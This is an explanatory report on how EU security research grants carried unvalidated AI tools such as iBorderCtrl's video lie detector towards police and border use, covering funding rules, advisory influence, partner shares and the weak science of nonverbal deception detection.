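# How publicly funded research moves unvalidated AI tools towards use by police and border guards

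## How a security research grant works, from call to final report

iBorderCtrl was a European Union research project that ran from September 2016 to August 2019 on a grant of about €4.5 million. Companies, universities and border authorities used the money to build a prototype system for checking travellers at land borders, and one of its components was a lie detector: software that judges from a traveller's face during an interview whether the traveller is telling the truth. How could a tool of that kind get from a research grant into daily use by police officers or border guards, and at which point would somebody have to show that it works?

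The EU funds projects like this through seven-year research programmes, Horizon 2020 from 2014 to 2020 and Horizon Europe from 2021 to 2027. Each has a part for civil security, which covers research for police forces, border guards, emergency services and operators of critical infrastructure. The European Commission, the EU's executive, decides what to fund, and the European Research Executive Agency (REA) runs the security grants on its behalf. The money goes to consortia, which are groups of companies, universities, institutes and public authorities that carry out a project together.

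The European Commission's *Horizon Europe Work Programme 2026-2027 General Annexes* (2026) contains the current rules for a grant, from application to last payment. iBorderCtrl won its grant under the Horizon 2020 version of these rules.

### The work programme and its budget

A grant starts with a work programme, a document in which the Commission sets out the research it wants, usually over a two-year period. It contains calls, which are published invitations to apply, and each call consists of topics. According to EUbusiness, a news site on EU affairs, Horizon Europe as a whole has a budget of €93.5 billion, and its main work programme for 2026–2027 has €14 billion.

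Civil security gets a small share of that. In the European Commission's *Horizon Europe Work Programme 2026-2027 Civil Security for Society* (2025) the budget is €190.13 million for 2026 and €203.62 million for 2027, together a little under 3% of the €14 billion. It divides as follows, in millions of euros:

| Purpose | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Crime and terrorism | 40.67 | 36.83 |
| External borders | 21.33 | 30.00 |
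| Infrastructure | 22.67 | 19.67 |
| Disasters | 32.50 | 30.67 |
| Support for security innovation in general | 13.83 | 12.33 |
| Cybersecurity, through a separate EU centre | 56.20 | 71.80 |
| Outside experts, studies and events | 2.93 | 2.32 |

Police and border topics take about a third. Most of them offer between €3 million and €6 million per project, so iBorderCtrl, at €4.5 million, would be typical in size today. The EU's governments are negotiating the programme for 2028–2034. All the amounts in the Council of the European Union's *Horizon Europe Package* (2026), a draft from June 2026, still depend on the talks over the EU's long-term budget.

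### The call and the proposal

For each topic, the Commission describes a problem, the results it hopes for and the sum it thinks a project needs. iBorderCtrl responded to a 2015 topic, *Border crossing points topic 1*, which is still on CORDIS, the Commission's public database of research projects. The Commission wanted faster ways to check people at land borders, whether on foot or in cars, buses and trains. It suggested using travellers' own phones and portable equipment for the guards, wanted better detection of forged documents, and expected border guards to test the results in a realistic scenario. It considered €2 million to €5 million per project appropriate.

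The applicants proposed the lie detection, which the topic text does not mention. Their project summary on CORDIS, written when the project was still called iCROSS, includes a short automated interview with an avatar before the journey, "subject to lie detection", and more lie detection while an officer interviews the traveller at the border. A topic defines the problem and leaves the method largely to applicants, so a doubtful method can enter a project without any official having ordered it. The first outsiders to look at it are the experts who score the proposal.

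Under the current rules, a consortium needs at least three independent organisations from three countries. One must be in an EU member state, and the others in member states or in countries that have joined the programme by agreement. The border topics for 2026–2027 also require at least two border or coast guard authorities, from two countries, as full members of the consortium. In some topics a customs authority also counts. The application is limited to 40 pages, or 45 where the Commission pays a lump sum, as it does in the border topics. It must cover the method, the work plan, the role of each partner and a plan for using the results, so a proposal for a system with half a dozen components can give each one a few pages at most.

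### Scoring

REA first checks the formal conditions. A committee of independent outside experts then gives each proposal a mark out of five on each of three criteria:

- Excellence. Are the objectives clear, and do they go beyond what exists? Is the method sound, including the concepts, models and assumptions under it?
- Impact. Is there a credible path to the outcomes that the Commission wants, and are the plans for spreading and using the results good enough?
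- Quality and efficiency of the implementation. Are the work plan and resources adequate, and do the partners between them have the necessary skills?

A proposal must score at least 3 on each of the three criteria and at least 10 in total. REA then funds proposals in order of rank until the topic's budget runs out.

A proposal's rank depends partly on the type of grant. A research and innovation action, or research action for short, is meant to produce new knowledge or find out whether something is feasible. An innovation action is closer to the market and can include piloting and large-scale trials of a product. When ranking proposals for innovation actions, the European Commission multiplies the impact mark by 1.5. If one proposal gets 5 for excellence, 3 for impact and 4 for implementation, and another gets 3, 5 and 4, both have 12 points. In a research action, the first would win the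 tie on its excellence mark, unless one of them covers a part of the topic that higher-ranked proposals have missed. In an innovation action, the second would win by 14.5 points to 13.5.

Scientific validity is evidence that a tool measures what it claims to measure, in people and conditions like those of its intended use. It falls under the excellence criterion, where experts should examine assumptions such as the idea that lying shows in the face. But they give one mark for the whole criterion, so an expert who doubts one component and admires the rest of the system can honestly award a 4. A panel can still mark the proposal below 3 if it finds the flaw serious enough, but it would then be rejecting the passport scanner along with the lie detector.

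The panel's scientific judgement is also final. The coordinator, the partner that represents the consortium, can complain within 30 days, but only about the procedure. People outside the consortium have no standing in this review.

Applicants hear the result about five months after the deadline and sign the grant agreement about eight months after it. The deadline for the 2026 security call was 5 November 2026. In *Opportunities in the call-2026 of Cluster-3 “Civil Security” Horizon Europe*, a briefing from Spain's official contact points for applicants, Martínez and Ripa (2026) expect scoring to last until March 2027 and projects to start between May and September 2027.

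### The grant agreement and the money

A consortium whose proposal scores well is invited to prepare a grant agreement. In the months before signature, the agency verifies the partners' legal status and finances, and proposals that raise ethical issues go through a separate ethics review. The consortium and an EU project officer then settle the contract's start date, duration and maximum amount, and a list of what the partners will deliver.

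The EU pays up to 100% of eligible costs in a research action and up to 70% in an innovation action, though non-profit bodies can get 100% in both. A university or a police force can therefore join either kind at no cost to itself, while a company in an innovation action has to cover at least 30% of its costs. iBorderCtrl was a research action. *iBorderCtrl*, a profile by AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decision-making, gives the EU's share of the project's €4,501,877.50 budget as 100%, so no company in the consortium had to put its own money into the lie detector during those three years.

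Much of the money arrives early, in an advance that is normally 160% of the average grant per reporting period. For a grant of €4 million with two reporting periods, the average is €2 million, so the advance is €3.2 million, less a contribution of between €200,000 and €320,000 to an insurance fund that covers partners who fail to repay. Further payments follow the periodic reports, and after the last report the agency works out the final amount. It may cut the grant for poor implementation or breach of obligations, but not because a component turns out not to work, provided that the partners did what they had promised. That is reasonable for research, where a negative result can be useful, but it means that the final payment is not evidence that the tool works.

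For the 2026–2027 border topics, the Commission has replaced reimbursement of actual costs with lump sums, which it fixes in the grant agreement based on the consortium's estimated budget.

### Deliverables, reviews and the final report

Deliverables are the reports and products that a consortium must hand to the funder. iBorderCtrl's included technical descriptions, progress reports, ethics documents and publicity material. CORDIS's *Intelligent Portable Border Control System* links to items including a flyer, yearly communication reports and the project's web portal. The cover of iBorderCtrl's *D7.3 Dissemination and communication plan* (2017) lists one partner as editor and twelve others as contributors, including the two reviewers.

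The Commission hires outside experts to review running projects, and its security budget has €0.8 million a year for expert contracts. In many of the 2026–2027 topics, it has added a halfway check, a deliverable in which police officers or border guards from the consortium assess what the project has achieved so far. They can judge whether a device is quick, sturdy and easy to use, but they are poorly placed to judge whether a deception score picks out liars, since they seldom learn afterwards which travellers lied.

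A project ends with a final report, which includes a summary for the public. The iBorderCtrl partners wrote in CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2* that the work "was successfully completed and validated the basic concept", and that pilots in three countries had given promising results for individual modules. They listed conditions for commercial development, including a legal analysis and links to existing police and border databases. The summary contains no error rate for the lie detector or any other module.

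Every full application must include a plan for exploiting and disseminating the results, with a sales strategy if the partners expect to sell a product. Some obligations concerning the results continue for up to four years after the project ends. For example, partners must tell the funder if their results could contribute to European or international standards, and in some topics the funder may object if they transfer or exclusively license them.

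iBorderCtrl's partners took exploitation seriously. AlgorithmWatch obtained a technical deliverable, D4.1, in which they wrote that industry was the main developer, that the aim was to have real products one day, and that they had designed each part for quick use in the real world once the funding ended. In 2021 the Commission told the news agency Reuters that iBorderCtrl "was not expected to deliver ready-made technologies or products". AlgorithmWatch calls this a fundamental contradiction. It looks more like two answers to different questions, since a research action owes the funder a tested prototype while its partners may hope for a market afterwards. Still, a funder that demands a plan for using the results cannot treat later use as a surprise.

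### Technology readiness levels

To describe how far a technology has come, the Commission uses technology readiness levels (TRLs), a scale from 1 to 9. In paraphrase:

| TRL | State of the technology |
|---|---|
| 1 | Researchers have observed the basic principles |
| 2 | They have formulated a concept for a technology |
| 3 | An experiment has given a proof of the concept |
| 4 | The technology has passed validation in a laboratory |
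| 5 | It has passed validation in a relevant environment |
| 6 | Its makers have demonstrated it in a relevant environment |
| 7 | They have demonstrated a prototype of the system in an operational environment |
| 8 | The system is complete and qualified |
| 9 | The actual system has proved itself in an operational environment |

A relevant environment, such as a mock checkpoint, resembles the place where a tool is meant to be used. An operational environment is a place where the work is actually done.

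The scale indicates whether a system works in a given setting, and a system can work even if one of its components measures nothing. In a simplified version of iBorderCtrl's design, for example, a traveller at home answers questions from an animated border guard on a screen. Software turns video of the traveller into a deception score. A second program combines that score with the results of passport and face checks into a risk rating, which a guard at the border reads on a handheld device.

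For TRL 4, the partners run this chain in a laboratory, with colleagues as travellers. The test succeeds if the video uploads, the score reaches the second program and the rating appears on the device. For TRL 5, they repeat it at a mock checkpoint, with border guards holding the devices. For TRL 7, they repeat it with the prototype at a real crossing point, with volunteers, in bad weather and over a weak mobile connection. If a random number generator replaced the deception software, the system would still climb from TRL 4 to TRL 7, because the video would still upload and the rating would still appear.

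A different experiment would show that the software was producing random numbers. It needs participants who resemble the travellers at that border, and the researchers must know for certain which of them lied. The researchers then count how many liars the software flags and how many truthful people it flags by mistake (false positives). Engineers may well include such an experiment in "validation" at levels 4 and 5, and good ones would, but the Commission's definitions do not require it.

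A technology is supposed to stay at level 1 of the scale until someone has observed its basic principles. But the definitions don't specify how much evidence the lower levels require, so a small experiment can pass for a proof of concept. The psychologists Kristina Suchotzki and Matthias Gamer, whom AlgorithmWatch quotes, found in 2024 that the few published tests of the lie detector behind iBorderCtrl had fewer than 40 participants each, most of them white Europeans. The reported accuracy was high, but Suchotzki and Gamer saw no sign that anyone had repeated the tests on larger, independent samples before the EU paid for the next stage.

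A single TRL for a whole system also reveals little about its least mature part. The call topic for iBorderCtrl had a target of TRL 5, but the partners reported that their modules used technologies at different stages of maturity. Palm vein scanners and passport readers were products before the project began, and the project combined them with an experimental lie detector.

The border topics for 2026–2027 still use the scale much as the 2015 topic did. The European Commission expects innovation actions to reach TRL 6–7 and research actions TRL 4–5. Applicants must also explain how they will measure the level they achieve and how the technology would reach the next levels.

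Some current topics set requirements beyond readiness. For border surveillance, the Commission wants measurable gains in detection range and accuracy. The clearest example is a topic on age assessment, the methods by which authorities estimate whether a young asylum seeker without papers is a child. It offers €1.33 million for one project, which is not allowed to develop new methods. The project must compare the scientific reliability of existing methods, including their sensitivity (the share of real cases that a test catches) and specificity (the share of other people whom it correctly clears), and their risks to fundamental rights. The Commission can therefore fund a test of validity through a dedicated topic, but the general rules do not make a comparable study a condition for building a tool.

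### Pilot, deployment and uptake

A pilot is a time-limited trial of a prototype, often with volunteers, in or near the place where it is meant to be used. iBorderCtrl held its pilots in Hungary, Latvia and Greece. Deployment, or operational use, means that an authority uses the tool in its ordinary work. A pilot can look like deployment because it may take place at a working border crossing with serving guards, but a volunteer whom the software wrongly flags goes home, while a traveller may be searched or miss a train. TRL 7 describes a prototype that has been shown to work in the field, whether or not any authority has adopted it.

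Uptake, in the strict sense, is the adoption of a research result by an authority or a company after the grant ends. The Commission uses the word more loosely. In the border part of the work programme, it covers industrialisation, commercialisation, acquisition and deployment, and a few lines later also piloting, testing and validation. By that wording, a consortium achieves uptake if it wins follow-on funding (later public money to develop, buy or install what an earlier grant produced) and spends it on another pilot, even if no border guard relies on the tool.

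The European Commission sees low uptake as the problem. It says practitioners now use many tools from EU security research, but still calls the uptake of successful results "a constant challenge". Its remedies include practitioners in every consortium, the mid-project check, and links to the EU funds from which member states buy border and police equipment. It also encourages Frontex, the EU's border agency, and Europol, its police agency, to test and validate research results far more often. These tests could catch a tool that does not measure what its makers claim, if the agencies checked for that, but the Commission sets no standard of proof for them.

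## Who shapes the calls and who receives the money

The European Commission writes the topics that consortia apply to, and since 2003 outside groups have advised it on them. Many members of these groups have come from companies and research institutes that compete for the grants. Statewatch, a civil liberties group that monitors EU policing and border policy, has followed them for two decades. In *Arming Big Brother*, a study for Statewatch and the Transnational Institute, Hayes (2006) linked the rise of EU security research to the blurring line between military, intelligence and police work. Statewatch's *Market Forces* (2017) is the fullest account. Statewatch opposes much of what the programme funds, and its writing reflects this, but it takes its figures largely from official documents, EU open data and the programme's formal evaluation.

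### The advisory groups

The Group of Personalities met for the first time on 6 October 2003. Companies held eight of its 29 seats, and the other members came from EU institutions, defence ministries, research institutes and the European Parliament. Four days later the Commission announced that it would put the group's recommendations into a policy paper. It published the paper in February 2004, a month before the group's own report. The paper largely repeated the recommendations and set aside €65 million for a trial programme, but the Commission had not consulted the member states or the Parliament about the money. The trial paid for 39 projects, and companies that mainly sold arms and other military equipment led 23 of them.

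The European Security Research Advisory Board followed in 2005 and 2006, with 50 members. Member states held 18 seats, the defence and security industries 14, and universities and research institutes another 14. Europol and the European Defence Agency had one each. The Commission presented the other two members as civil liberties groups and think tanks, a description Statewatch disputes.

Companies held about a quarter of the seats on each body, and a similar share in the European Security Research and Innovation Forum, where they had 16 of 65 seats between 2007 and 2009. But research institutes and universities apply for the same grants, and together with companies they held a majority on the advisory board, with 28 of its 50 seats.

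The board's report of September 2006 set the priorities for the first full programme, which ran from 2007 to 2013 with €1.4 billion under the Seventh Framework Programme (FP7), the predecessor of Horizon 2020. Five of the board's research areas, including border security, reappeared in FP7 with little more than a change of name and received 87% of the funding. The Commission added "security and society", which received 9%. The forum asked for €1 billion a year and did not get it, but Horizon 2020 did include schemes it had asked for, in which public authorities steer the development of a product and commit themselves to buying it.

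A standing advisory group has also suggested topics for the work programmes since 2007. That year, five of its 20 experts worked for organisations affiliated with the European Organisation for Security (EOS), the industry's main lobby group. By 2010, seven of 22 did. Two large applied research institutes, Fraunhofer in Germany and TNO in the Netherlands, also had members in the group, as did the Polish Border Guard and several interior ministries.

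In 2015 the Commission complained that the group had not lived up to its expectations and planned a new membership in which industry representatives "will be more numerous than in the past". The group's new chairman was Alberto de Benedictis, a former senior employee of the Italian arms company Finmeccanica and former chairman of the defence industry lobby group ASD. Its members also included police officials, academics and, in 2016, the UN special rapporteur on privacy. In 2017 they included two Fraunhofer employees, one of whose jobs included applying for EU research projects.

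### Governments, Parliament and Frontex

The advisers only suggest topics. A programme committee of officials from the member states has to approve each work programme, and the European Commission sends them drafts for discussion. The draft security part of the Commission's *Horizon 2020 Work Programme 2018-2020* carries a notice that it contains only the preliminary views of Commission staff. Governments can change or stop a topic at the draft stage, but Statewatch objects that the advisory group has by then already shaped the list of topics they discuss.

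Elected politicians have also pulled the programme towards industry. In November 2011, the Commission proposed merging security research into a wider Horizon 2020 theme, "Inclusive, innovative and secure societies", alongside research on subjects such as inequality. Parliament and the governments removed security research from that theme and gave it its own budget of almost €1.7 billion. Christian Ehler, a German member of the European Parliament who had sat on both the advisory board and the forum, proposed dozens of amendments, some of which failed. Philippe Lamberts, a Green member, wanted security projects to consult the EU's data protection supervisor, its fundamental rights agency and civil society organisations. None of his specific amendments passed.

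Industry has also lost arguments. The lobby group EOS wanted a formal partnership of companies and public authorities to guide security technology from risk analysis to purchase. It used a research project for which the EU paid €1.4 million to develop the plan, which would have given its own members a larger role. But Commission officials noted in 2015 that security research policy "remains a competence of the EU institutions", and they never adopted the plan as a whole.

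Frontex can influence research topics in more than one way. It had a seat in the standing advisory group in 2014 and 2015, and its 2019 legal mandate requires it to help the Commission and the member states identify research themes. It also meets researchers directly. The conference guide of the European Association for Biometrics, EAB (2018), lists a Frontex official's opening keynote on the agency's role in border security research, and iBorderCtrl among the projects reporting in the next session. This is evidence of contact, but not of any Frontex view on the lie detector. The agency's influence over topics is easier to defend than a vendor's because it does not compete for the sales that follow, but it does have an interest in more border technology, since its job is border control.

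### Overlap between advisers and winners

Many of the largest recipients of FP7 security money had helped design the programme. Fraunhofer received €51.5 million for its part in 85 projects, more than any other organisation, and TNO received €30 million for its part in 54. The French electronics and arms group Thales received the most of any company, with €28.5 million from 63 projects. According to Statewatch (2017), these totals had risen by the end of 2016 to €65.7 million for Fraunhofer, €33.5 million for TNO and €33.1 million for Thales.

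The ten leading companies and ten leading institutes listed in *Market Forces* together received about €302 million under FP7, a little over a fifth of the budget. Private companies received 40% of the budget, or almost €552 million, and research institutes received 25%. Fraunhofer received less than 4% of the budget but took part in more than a quarter of the projects. A small set of organisations therefore appears repeatedly as partners, but none of them dominates the budget.

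Statewatch's *The European security-industrial complex*, a summary of the organisation's studies, describes an apparent conflict of interest in which the same companies and institutes shape the agenda, win the research money and then try to sell the results to the governments that paid for them. A 2010 academic study for the European Parliament similarly found that security agencies and industry framed the research around their own concerns, and a 2014 study for the Parliament concluded that the programme "puts research at the service of industry rather than society".

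The big institutes and companies have the staff and experience to win grants without a seat on an advisory board, and the Commission would naturally ask them for advice. The overlap therefore does not prove that a seat helps them win. Statewatch does not compare advisers with similar organisations that never sat on a board, so it cannot separate the two explanations. Advisers don't score proposals, although ASD reported in 2015 that it was working to get more industry people into the pool from which the Commission picks its scorers. There is much better evidence that advisers influenced the choice of research subjects, because the advisory board's list of research areas became the programme's list.

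The EU's separate military research fund has a similar history. According to the Transnational Institute's *Fanning the Flames*, nine of the 16 members of the group that advised on the fund from 2015 had ties to arms companies, arms research institutes or ASD. ENAAT, a network of groups opposed to the arms trade, reported in *Who gets most of EU funding for military research and development?* (2020) that seven of the top ten recipients were former members of the advisory group.

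In 2025 a dispute broke out over public money for spyware companies, whose software secretly reads the contents of phones and computers. Such money can come from several sources, of which only Horizon grants are EU civil research grants. The Internal Security Fund goes to national governments, which can buy equipment with it. The European Defence Fund pays for military development, and national subsidies have their own rules. Readers can therefore learn little about the research programme from a list of payments to spyware makers until the payments are sorted by fund.

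An older case shows why the purpose of the grant matters too. Verint Systems, an Israeli surveillance company, led the FP7 project HEMOLIA, for which the EU paid €3 million. The research grant funded an intrusive system, though not spyware, for detecting money laundering using telecoms data as well as bank records.

### iBorderCtrl, partner by partner

CORDIS data give the EU's contribution to each partner:

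| Partner | Country | Type and known role | EU money (€) |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Dynamics | Luxembourg | IT company, coordinator | 863,000 |
| Institute of Communication and Computer Systems | Greece | Research institute | 600,000 |
| JAS Technologie | Poland | Technology company | 512,250 |
| Everis Aeroespacial y Defensa | Spain | Aerospace and defence company | 437,000 |
| Manchester Metropolitan University | UK | University, source of the lie detector | 387,987 |
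| Leibniz University Hannover | Germany | University, with publications on data protection law | 346,640 |
| Stremble Ventures | Cyprus | Technology company | 345,000 |
| ITTI | Poland | IT company, editor of the communication plan | 276,750 |
| BioSec | Hungary | Biometrics company | 226,250 |
| TrainOSE | Greece | Train operator | 165,000 |
| National Police Headquarters | Hungary | Police force | 146,250 |
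| State Border Guard | Latvia | Border authority | 99,000 |
| Center for Security Studies (KEMEA) | Greece | Security research centre | 96,750 |
| Border Guard Headquarters | Poland | Border authority | 0 |

The six technology companies received €2.66 million, or 59% of the grant. The two universities and the Greek computing institute received 30%, and the three police and border authorities received 5% between them. The Polish Border Guard received nothing, and the project held no pilot in Poland.

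The lie detector made the project notorious but accounts for a modest part of the spending. Manchester Metropolitan University received less than 9% of the grant, and some of that will have paid for other work. Most of the money went to partners with no obvious stake in whether lying shows in the face. Their work was to scan documents, connect software and demonstrate the system, and they would have kept their share even if one component was weak.

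The coordinator, European Dynamics, had registered as a small or medium-sized enterprise. Little in the table supports the view that large arms companies run the programme, and Fraunhofer and Thales, the largest recipients of FP7 money, do not appear in it.

### TRESSPASS, a larger consortium with some of the same members

TRESSPASS ran from June 2018 to November 2021 and set out to sort travellers by risk at airports, ports and land crossings, so that guards could check some more strictly than others. The risk-based approach came from the Commission this time. The call topic was "Risk-based screening at border crossing", according to *TRESSPASS White paper on standardisation for risk based border crossing points* by van Rest, Alexander and colleagues. One of the tools, MMCAT, analysed video of interviews for facial movements, gestures and posture that might indicate insincerity or nervousness.

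The project cost €9.30 million, of which the EU paid €7.90 million, according to a leaflet from TRESSPASS (2019). CORDIS lists 25 organisations, but two were affiliates of other partners and one left early, which makes 22 full partners. From the names in AlgorithmWatch's *TRESSPASS*, the 25 divide as follows:

| Kind | Number | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Institutes and universities | 8 | Demokritos (coordinator) and KEMEA in Greece, TNO, Fraunhofer, the Polish military's technical university, a software research centre in Austria, and the universities of Freiburg and Maynooth |
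| Authorities | 5 | Polish Border Guard, Greek police, Greece's revenue authority and maritime ministry, Dutch defence ministry |
| Operators of sites | 2 | Schiphol airport, Piraeus port |
| Companies | 10 | Two from the European Dynamics group, two from the Italian consultancy Rina, Space Hellas, Infil, Zanasi, ICTS, APSS, Vicarious Perception Technologies |

TRESSPASS was an innovation action, in which only companies must cover part of their own costs, at least 30%. The partners covered €1.40 million themselves. If each partner received the highest rate it was eligible for, the companies, including the airport and the port, had costs of about €4.7 million, half of the project's total, and received about €3.3 million from the EU. Unlike the companies in iBorderCtrl, they stood to lose their own money if nothing came of the project.

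Some of the members had long experience of EU security projects. Under FP7, Demokritos had taken part in 19 and KEMEA in 27. The partners noted in CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 3* that consortium members had coordinated iBorderCtrl and two airport security projects, FLYSEC and XP-DITE, and that TRESSPASS built on the results of all three.

The project shared only the European Dynamics group, KEMEA and the Polish Border Guard with iBorderCtrl. The partners that tested MMCAT in 2019 were TNO and a company that the project documents call VV, apparently Vicarious Perception Technologies, and neither had been in iBorderCtrl. AlgorithmWatch's profile of iBorderCtrl therefore overstates the overlap when it attributes MMCAT to "the same consortium".

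### What each partner gains

Research grants bring a company revenue, but gaining a customer may be worth more. After three years in a consortium with the company, a border authority knows its engineers and has tried its equipment, and the company can mention that authority when it approaches others. Veridos, a German supplier of border control systems, says that research projects strengthen its know-how. In the announcement of its role in D4FLY, Veridos described the project as its fourth EU research project in recent years and called itself a trusted partner of many governments.

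iBorderCtrl's partners began advertising before they had a product. In a progress report that AlgorithmWatch obtained, they wrote that they had already put "their expansion of services" on their websites, partly to attract partners for follow-up projects. They also pointed out that their system had many features planned for two new EU border databases. It was a sensible sales argument, since governments would have to spend money on those systems anyway.

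Institutes and universities gain staff posts, publications and a record that helps with the next application. By early 2019, the CORDIS data listed six publications from iBorderCtrl. Judging by their titles, none was a test of the lie detector. They included evidence that James O'Shea of Manchester submitted to a UK House of Lords committee on artificial intelligence, and short pieces on data protection law.

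Ethics and law can be a speciality in the same way. On its *TRESSPASS* page, Freiburg's Centre for Security and Society describes its leading role in ethics, law and data protection, which it says built on its earlier work in XP-DITE. Such experience is useful to a consortium, but it also means that some of the people who raise concerns inside a project depend on similar projects for funding.

Data can matter as much as money, because software that analyses faces or movement needs recordings of people, preferably in airports and at checkpoints, where outsiders cannot easily film. TRESSPASS's developers first proposed using video of people who had not consented, mostly in public places. After objections inside the project, they replaced it with a new dataset, which they recorded in a day at Lelystad Airport in the Netherlands. Some of the authorities and developers saw the ban on reusing older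 data as an unnecessary limit, according to a project report that AlgorithmWatch quotes.

The authorities get little money and usually no finished product, but they see the technology early and have a say in its design. In TRESSPASS they led their own pilots, and the partners reported that the Dutch border guard had started work on bringing risk-based operations at large crossing points to technology readiness level 8. The authorities also have a strong bargaining position, because a border consortium cannot apply without them. They could use it to insist on evidence that a component works before they join a proposal.

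TRESSPASS's partners also wrote a white paper on standards and a roadmap with policy options for their funder, the Commission. One of the options would take about ten years to carry out in full. According to CORDIS, the partners suggested that member states would need high-level support and that parts of the consortium could help to build it. The winners of one call were therefore advising on policy that might lead to later calls, without a seat on any advisory group.

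### Who owns the results, and the duty to use them

Under the standard Horizon grant agreement, the EU pays for the results but does not own them. Each partner owns what it produces, and partners that produce something together own it jointly. Partners also keep ownership of what they bring into the project. EU institutions may use the results free of charge for their policies, but not commercially. The rights to the lie detector therefore stayed with its developers. Scientists at Manchester Metropolitan University held a patent on the underlying system and sold it through a company.

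Partners that own results have a duty to exploit them after the project ends. They can do this by selling a product or service, licensing the result, using it in further research or contributing it to a technical standard. Under Horizon Europe, if nobody has used a result within a year, the partners normally have to advertise it on a public platform to find someone who will. Partners only have to make an effort, so one that tries and finds no buyer has met the duty. The duty applies whether or not the tool has been shown to work.

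In TRESSPASS's 2021 exploitation plan, the partners expected MMCAT to reach the market in three to four years and to be the first tool of its kind for border security. If that failed, they would try other customers, such as lawyers questioning witnesses. The passages that AlgorithmWatch quotes do not include a negative scientific result among the reasons for changing course, though the authority that released the plan had blacked out parts of it.

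Putting iBorderCtrl's results to use would have required new law as well as customers. A 2017 project document, which Patrick Breyer, then a member of the European Parliament, later made public, contained a plan to lobby for changes to EU law that would allow authorities to use the project's technologies. According to AlgorithmWatch, the consortium had intended to lobby partly through the media. Companies often lobby for favourable laws, but this plan was part of a project that the EU funded in full.

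### Do these projects need vendors?

The case for including companies in the consortium is good. Few border forces employ enough engineers to build a complex system, let alone maintain it for ten or fifteen years. University researchers can build a prototype, but they move on when the grant ends. If no company wants to sell the result, nobody will repair it, update it or provide support when it fails at a crossing point. EOS argues more broadly that security is "often in a position of market failure" and that an ordinary market will not supply what governments need.

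Companies received the largest share of FP7's security budget, but their involvement was not enough to carry the results into use. The consultancy Technopolis evaluated the programme in 2015 and found that only seven of 61 completed projects had reported any patent or other registered intellectual property. There was one registration for every €7.7 million of EU money. A study for the Commission in 2010 had already found that the research attracted many companies but had not led to important purchases by authorities. TALOS, a border patrol robot with €13 million of EU funding, involved manufacturers such as Israel Aerospace Industries, yet its reviewers conceded that it might be too complex for border agencies to use.

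Patents are an imperfect measure, because companies often keep software secret and some products take years to appear. More than three quarters of the participants Technopolis surveyed thought the programme had met its objectives, but they were judging their own projects. The clearest success the evaluators found was that suppliers and authorities now knew each other better, which has some value but may not be worth €1.4 billion.

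The argument for vendors justifies having companies build and maintain systems, but not the role they have also had in choosing topics and judging their own tools. The Commission already separates development from evaluation in its current topic on age assessment. In iBorderCtrl, the only published scientific tests of the lie detector came from the university that had developed it. An independent test would probably have cost a small part of the €2.66 million that went to the technology companies.

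## What the science says about automated lie detection

iBorderCtrl's lie detector was a version of Silent Talker, a system that scientists at Manchester Metropolitan University had been testing for about ten years when the project started. In an early announcement, *Intelligent lie-detector*, the university reported significantly better results than those of the polygraph, a machine that records pulse, blood pressure and breathing during questioning. It added that banks and insurance companies were already interested. The developers of the border version, O'Shea, Crockett and colleagues (2018), in *Intelligent Deception Detection through Machine Based Interviewing*, describe how it works and how they tested it.

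### From a video to a score

The software processes the video of a traveller's interview with the avatar in five steps:

1. Small neural networks, which are programs that learn a task from examples, find the head and the eyes in each frame.
2. Detectors record the state of each of these objects. For the left eye, one detector gives a 1 if the eye is closed and a 0 if it is not, and another does the same for "half closed".
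3. The software follows each state over one second, or 30 frames. The developers call such a sequence a channel. There are 38 channels, covering the eyes, the face, the angle of the head and a few other things.
4. It condenses the channels into a list of 38 numbers for that second, provided that it has found the face and both eyes.
5. A final neural network turns the list into a score between -1 (truthful) and +1 (deceptive).

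The developers train the final network on videos of people they know to be lying or telling the truth. Training automatically adjusts the network until its scores match the known answers, so the developers never specify which movements it should treat as suspicious.

An answer's score is the average score of its one-second samples. An average of -0.05 or less counts as truthful, 0.05 or more as deceptive, and anything in between as unknown. For example, an answer with four samples scoring 0.6, -0.2, 0.1 and -0.1 averages 0.1, so it counts as deceptive. If the last sample scored -0.5 instead, the average would be 0 and the result unknown. If it scored -0.9, the average would be -0.1 and the answer would count as truthful.

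In the planned final version, the scores would affect the interview as well as the risk rating, because the avatar would change its manner between questions depending on the traveller's last score.

### Does lying show in the face?

The system can work only if lying changes how faces move, in much the same way in different people. O'Shea and colleagues expect this because liars may feel stress, have to think harder, try to control their behaviour or enjoy fooling someone. *Nonverbal cues to deception*, a study of a mock crime in China, traces such expectations to theories about emotion, mental effort and attempted control. The theory about emotion goes back to the psychologist Paul Ekman, who proposed in 1969 that feelings a liar tries to hide still show in the face and body.

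Truthful people have these experiences too. An honest traveller may worry about missing a train, struggle to remember an address and try hard to look calm. In *Reading Lies*, a review of the research, Vrij, Hartwig and Granhag (2019) add that liars may feel less guilt than one would expect, because people find it easy to excuse their own lies.

The standard source on individual cues is a 2003 meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) by the psychologist Bella DePaulo and her colleagues. It covers 158 cues, but Vrij and colleagues concentrate on the 50 that at least six studies had examined. Of those, 35 were at least partly nonverbal, and 26 of the 35 had no relation to lying. For the other nine, the average gap between liars and truth tellers was 0.25 standard deviations (d = 0.25). With a gap of that size, the average liar shows more of the cue than about 60% of truthful people.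 A tester judging equal numbers of liars and truth tellers by the best possible cut-off on one such cue would be right about 55% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

Published studies may overstate how well non-verbal cues reveal lies. *Research on Non-verbal Signs of Lies and Deceit* cites an analysis by Luke, who found evidence that researchers in this field had left out non-significant results. The findings also contradict each other. According to *To freeze or not to freeze*, a study that used motion capture, liars moved their heads and legs less in some experiments and more in others. Vrij and colleagues knew of only one published experiment on lying and micro-expressions, the very brief facial expressions that Ekman considers revealing. Micro-expressions appeared in 14 of its video fragments, 2% of the total, and six of those 14 came from people who were telling the truth.

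O'Shea and colleagues agree that no single movement gives a liar away, but they propose that a computer can find combinations of many small movements that do. They distinguish the "microgestures" they measure, such as an eye going from open to half open, from Ekman's micro-expressions. Vrij and colleagues think that combinations may work better than single movements, and that researchers may often have measured behaviour too crudely. In one experiment, liars and truth tellers smiled equally often, but the liars' smiles were more often false, without the movement around the eyes.

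A 2014 meta-analysis by Hartwig and Bond covered studies in which researchers coded several nonverbal cues objectively and combined them by formula. These combinations were 67.68% accurate. In a 2006 meta-analysis covering almost 25,000 human observers, people were right 54% of the time, and 52% when they could only see the speaker. Silent Talker's central idea therefore has some support, though at that accuracy about one verdict in three is wrong.

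Hartwig and Bond found that signs of lying were no stronger in highly emotional settings than in trivial ones, probably because pressure makes honest people nervous as well. Developers therefore may not be able to count on real smugglers giving stronger signs than volunteers in a laboratory.

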